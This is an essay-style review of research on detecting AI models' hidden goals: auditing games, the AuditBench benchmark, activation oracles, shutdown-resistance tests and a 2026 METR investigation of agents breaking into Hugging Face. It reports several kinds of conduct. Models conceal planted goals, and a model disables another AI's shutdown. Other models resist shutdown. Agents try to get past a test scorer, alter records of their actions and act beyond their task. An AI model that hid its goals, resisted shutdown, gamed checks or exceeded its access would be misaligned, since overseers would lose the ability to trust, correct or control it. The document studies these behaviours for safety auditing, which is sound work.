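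On the other hand, a method only has to work on the systems people actually train. Perhaps those systems store their goals in a form that a fairly simple reporter can find, and the breaker's system with alien concepts never arises. ARC recognises that many optimists expect ELK to be easy in practice, or expect to get by with weaker AI systems until those can help solve the problem. It also welcomes experiments, including work on methods that succeed with realistic networks but might not scale indefinitely. Rejecting such a method because of one hypothetical failure would be a mistake if the alternative were no check at all.

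Another reason not to insist on the worst case for goals is that some possible systems have no definite goal, so no reporter can give the right answer about them. When an ELK method fails on some possible predictor, by contrast, there is still a fact about the diamond that a better method might report. The standard becomes workable again if the builder may restrict the game, either to systems that store an explicit score or to questions about what a system would do in fully described circumstances. With the first restriction, someone must show that the system at hand actually chooses by that score. With the second, the reporter must answer the hypothetical questions that ARC thinks might remain open even after researchers had solved narrow ELK.

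## What experiments on detecting goals have shown

Researchers have built crude goal reporters and tried them on language models. Usually one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. These tests can't satisfy ARC's worst-case standard, because they cover only the models that somebody trained, but they show how well existing methods work when there is a right answer to find.

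### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of test in 2025 and called it an "auditing game". Their model's goal was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and they also trained it to conceal this goal. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

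A team can play an auditing game only once, because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing the human teams with AI agents that can chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which show part of what goes on inside a network. A single agent found the same model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Even the higher rate may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing them.

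The agents relied mainly on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Search may work better for planted goals than for goals that arose by accident, because people who plant a goal have to put something about it into the training data, while an accidental goal might leave nothing so easy to recognise.

In one run, an agent using interpretability tools came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water. This confirmed the behavior but did not show what goal was behind it.

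### A benchmark of 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to compare auditing tools on more than one model. They made four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, and the other half from documents that described it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing to its behaviour.

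The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
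| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools all make the model write something outside its usual role. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Another tool has it write what a user would say next, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with particular words. A helper model supplies a wide variety of prompts for each technique. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agents used them too little or badly.

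Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity were less useful. On models that had learned from documents, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weaker, but lowered it by three or four percentage points when that training was stronger. The average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest models to audit, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles a future system with a secret of its own, so an average over all 56 models doesn't reliably predict how well an audit of any one system would work.

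Success on this benchmark also does not amount to discovering a goal. A few of the 14 descriptions mention something like a motive. For example, one model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, and another "cares strongly" about animals. But Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the training had worked by scoring how the models acted in test scenarios. If a model withholds information from people who might harm animals, this check does not show whether it cares about animals or has only picked up a habit of withholding such information.

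### False alarms

An agent had ten guesses, so a run could count as a success even if nine of them were wrong. An overseer with no answer key would have to work out which of the ten to believe. All 56 models also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Some tools produced false leads. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations that is intended to make its answers more honest. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agents wasted effort on these confessions. Petri's transcripts come largely from scenarios with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Half of the agents that read the summaries asked questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. These agents found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs,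 compared with 60 of 64 for agents with only chat. Agents also misread good evidence. The summaries for one model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which the agents attributed to sycophancy.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models and correctly identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, without accusing either of the other two. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, so the result is little evidence of how well an audit would work on a deceptively aligned system.

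### Asking the model

The simplest way to find a model's goal is to ask. Before they were trained not to confess, the models in *AuditBench* often admitted their hidden behaviours when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of these behaviours, which fits the earlier evidence that models can know their own common dispositions. After the training, the models confessed much less often but still behaved the same way. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to report.

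Training might also have the opposite effect and make models more candid. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests one such method, self-report fine-tuning. Each task gives the model a main objective and a hidden one, which it is told to keep strictly confidential. Another model, GPT-4.1, monitors the work and rates how suspicious it looks from 0 to 100. The researchers chose hidden objectives that would be hard for a monitor to spot but easy for models to achieve, so that it would be clear whether a model had pursued them.

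The hidden objective is always in the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, so the model can confess by repeating what it has just read. The test therefore measures whether a model will disclose information it certainly has. It doesn't show whether the same training would help with a goal that formed gradually in the network's weights and that the model may never have put into words. A model may also carry out a secret instruction because it obeys system prompts, in which case even a full confession of the instruction would leave out the motive.

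### Reading the model's activations

Reading a model's internal activity avoids relying on its candour. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, which makes an activation oracle the nearest existing thing to ARC's reporter. The researchers run the suspect model on a prompt and record its activations. They then give the oracle a question that contains placeholder symbols, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activity at those positions. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the result is

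h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different places have the same strength.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples come from a model with a planted secret, so the oracle has to generalize well beyond its training to find one.

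In one test, the suspect model plays Taboo, giving clues to a secret word it must never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another suspect model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle scored 59% on this task, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as methods that only prompt the model. The best of these has the model complete a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

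A harder test used six models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations before and after that training, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to describe what had changed. This approach scored about 2 out of 5, as did an earlier method. A score of 2 meant the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Higher scores may not have been attainable, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects. Still, the test shows only that the oracle can help identify the subject of a model's training.

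Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle often guesses wrong and, because it was not trained to express uncertainty, answers even when it has little information. It would fail ARC's criterion on ordinary facts. The researchers taught several models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people. When asked directly, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. Using the activations that followed a person's name, the oracle recovered about 14% of the answers in the open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the oracle because the facts may not have been firmly stored, as the models' own accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no questions.

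*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer from that text, like any other reader. On many tests it would score as well as an oracle that interpreted the activation itself. Such an oracle is close to ARC's human simulator. A goal reporter with the same fault would infer motives from what the model had written, so a model that wrote like a loyal assistant would fool it.

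Activation oracles can still be useful as a source of leads. One set of models in *AuditBench* expresses scepticism whenever a user brings up specific legislation on AI. In one of these models, an agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent that also had an activation oracle found it in 14. The oracle didn't have to be right every time, because the agent could check its suggestions by talking to the model.

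### Knowledge and goals in the same model

Researchers began testing whether they could elicit a model's knowledge before these audits. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models that answered questions correctly in most contexts but made systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The researchers could check the probes' results more confidently than a guess about a planted goal, because the correct answer to a sum does not depend on the model's training.

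None of these studies measures how well a single method detects both what a model knows and what it is trying to do. Karvonen and colleagues come closest with the game of Taboo. In one illustration, their oracle's answer includes both the secret word and the model's aim of getting the user to guess it. But they score only whether the oracle gets the word right, and all 20 of their Taboo models have the same aim. A better experiment would give several models the same knowledge but different goals, then test whether one reporter can identify both. If it got the facts right but confused the goals, researchers could measure how far success with beliefs carries over to motives.

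### Changing what the model is told

Other researchers have distinguished between two possible motives by changing a model's instructions, much as overseers could distinguish between the two bombers by telling them that the civilians had left. Palisade Research had found that some models interfere with a mechanism that is about to shut them down, which could be a sign that they want to survive. In 2025, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*.

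The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's own models. It had to work through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time, and submit all its answers at the end. When it made its third request, it received a warning that the next request would shut down the machine, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made the next request immediately. They ran 1,000 trials with each version of the instructions.

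| What the model was told | Trials in which it complied (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84 |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100 |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100 |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100 |

Submitting early or saving its work also counted as failing to comply, so the low figure in the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning in the second row, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. The researchers conclude that unclear instructions caused the resistance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial under the last three conditions.

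We can express what these results establish with a simple inequality. Write s for the value the model places on continuing to run, t for the value it places on finishing the problems, and o for the weight it gives to the instruction to allow shutdown. It resists if

s + t > o

A clearer instruction raises o, and it may also lower t by telling the model not to worry about the problems. Either change could end the resistance even if s were above zero. Once the model has submitted its answers, t is zero, so its compliance shows that s is no greater than o. Any wish to survive was therefore too weak to outweigh a clear instruction, but the model may still have had one. The researchers accept that their results leave room for a mild preference to survive. The 1,000 trials also don't rule out rare resistance. If the model resisted in 0.2% of cases, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing none.

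A commenter on the post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The commenter thought the model had recognised that staying on would help it achieve its goal, but had found explicit instructions more compelling. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning was specific to the task, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general drive to survive. The commenter answered that no general drive was needed, since an AI could apply the same reasoning to almost any task. Both accounts fit all five rows of the table. They differ over what a more capable model would do on a long task if it had not been told that shutdown came first, which the experiment did not test.

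The result also depends on whether the model believed what it read. When the model had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of trials. With a warning, it failed to comply less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. If the model never believed that anyone would wipe it, its compliance is weak evidence of how much it would mind being wiped. An ELK reporter could show which trials the model took seriously.

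Other models responded differently. Palisade's own study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models and found that their behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions reduced resistance in most of Palisade's tests, but in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clearer wording was less effective than the team's, even in the team's version of the test. A change of wording that separates two motives in one model may therefore fail to separate them in another.

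Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later tests in which researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used prompts that did not stress the importance of completing goals. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings. This makes excessive zeal for an assigned task a less likely explanation. Several others remain, including loyalty to the other AI and a tendency to play out the kind of story the scenario suggests.

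### A motive that nobody planted

In all the auditing games, somebody knew in advance what the investigators should find. When a real system misbehaves, investigators have to infer its motive without a known answer to check against. Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the kind of narrow training used to plant goals changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways researchers can interpret, whereas a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Anthropic also warns that artificial behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

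In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

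The agents' beliefs provide much of the support for this finding. Many agents had realised that their tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and agents had found another way to work out the required answers. But they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they had much more to gain from learning how to get past the scorer than from a stolen answer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could simply have submitted their answers. Someone who knew only how the scorer actually worked would have struggled to understand what they did.

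The agents' written reasoning also supports this. METR had an AI system analyse the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every motive each agent expressed. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

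These numbers are uncertain. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common labels, so the finding depends on which motive the AI system judged to be the main one. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and it had no time to check the classifications carefully. If about 15 agents were in the wrong group, the leading motive would lose its lead. All 100 agents also joined in the same hour, well into the attack, and may have had different reasons from the agents that began it.

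Another reason for doubt is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Other copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the copy reading the records often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

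The method also assumes that the agents wrote down their real reasons. This has some support, since the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, in which they often incriminated themselves and openly acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. But the agents wrote that reasoning themselves, and an agent with another motive could have left that motive out.

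Even if METR is right about the scorer, it has identified an intention, and the agents' goal remains uncertain. Most seem to have wanted to understand the scorer so they could pass their tasks. But some risked their own results to gather information for other agents, which suggests they also cared about the group's success or had learned a habit of cooperating. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included working together. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

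The investigators might have learned more from a test like the one with the shutdown messages. They could have told new copies of the agents that the scorer checked only the final answer, and confirmed that the copies believed it. Agents that cared only about passing would then have had no reason to attack anyone. But about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had closed off access to after the incident, and METR could not question it.
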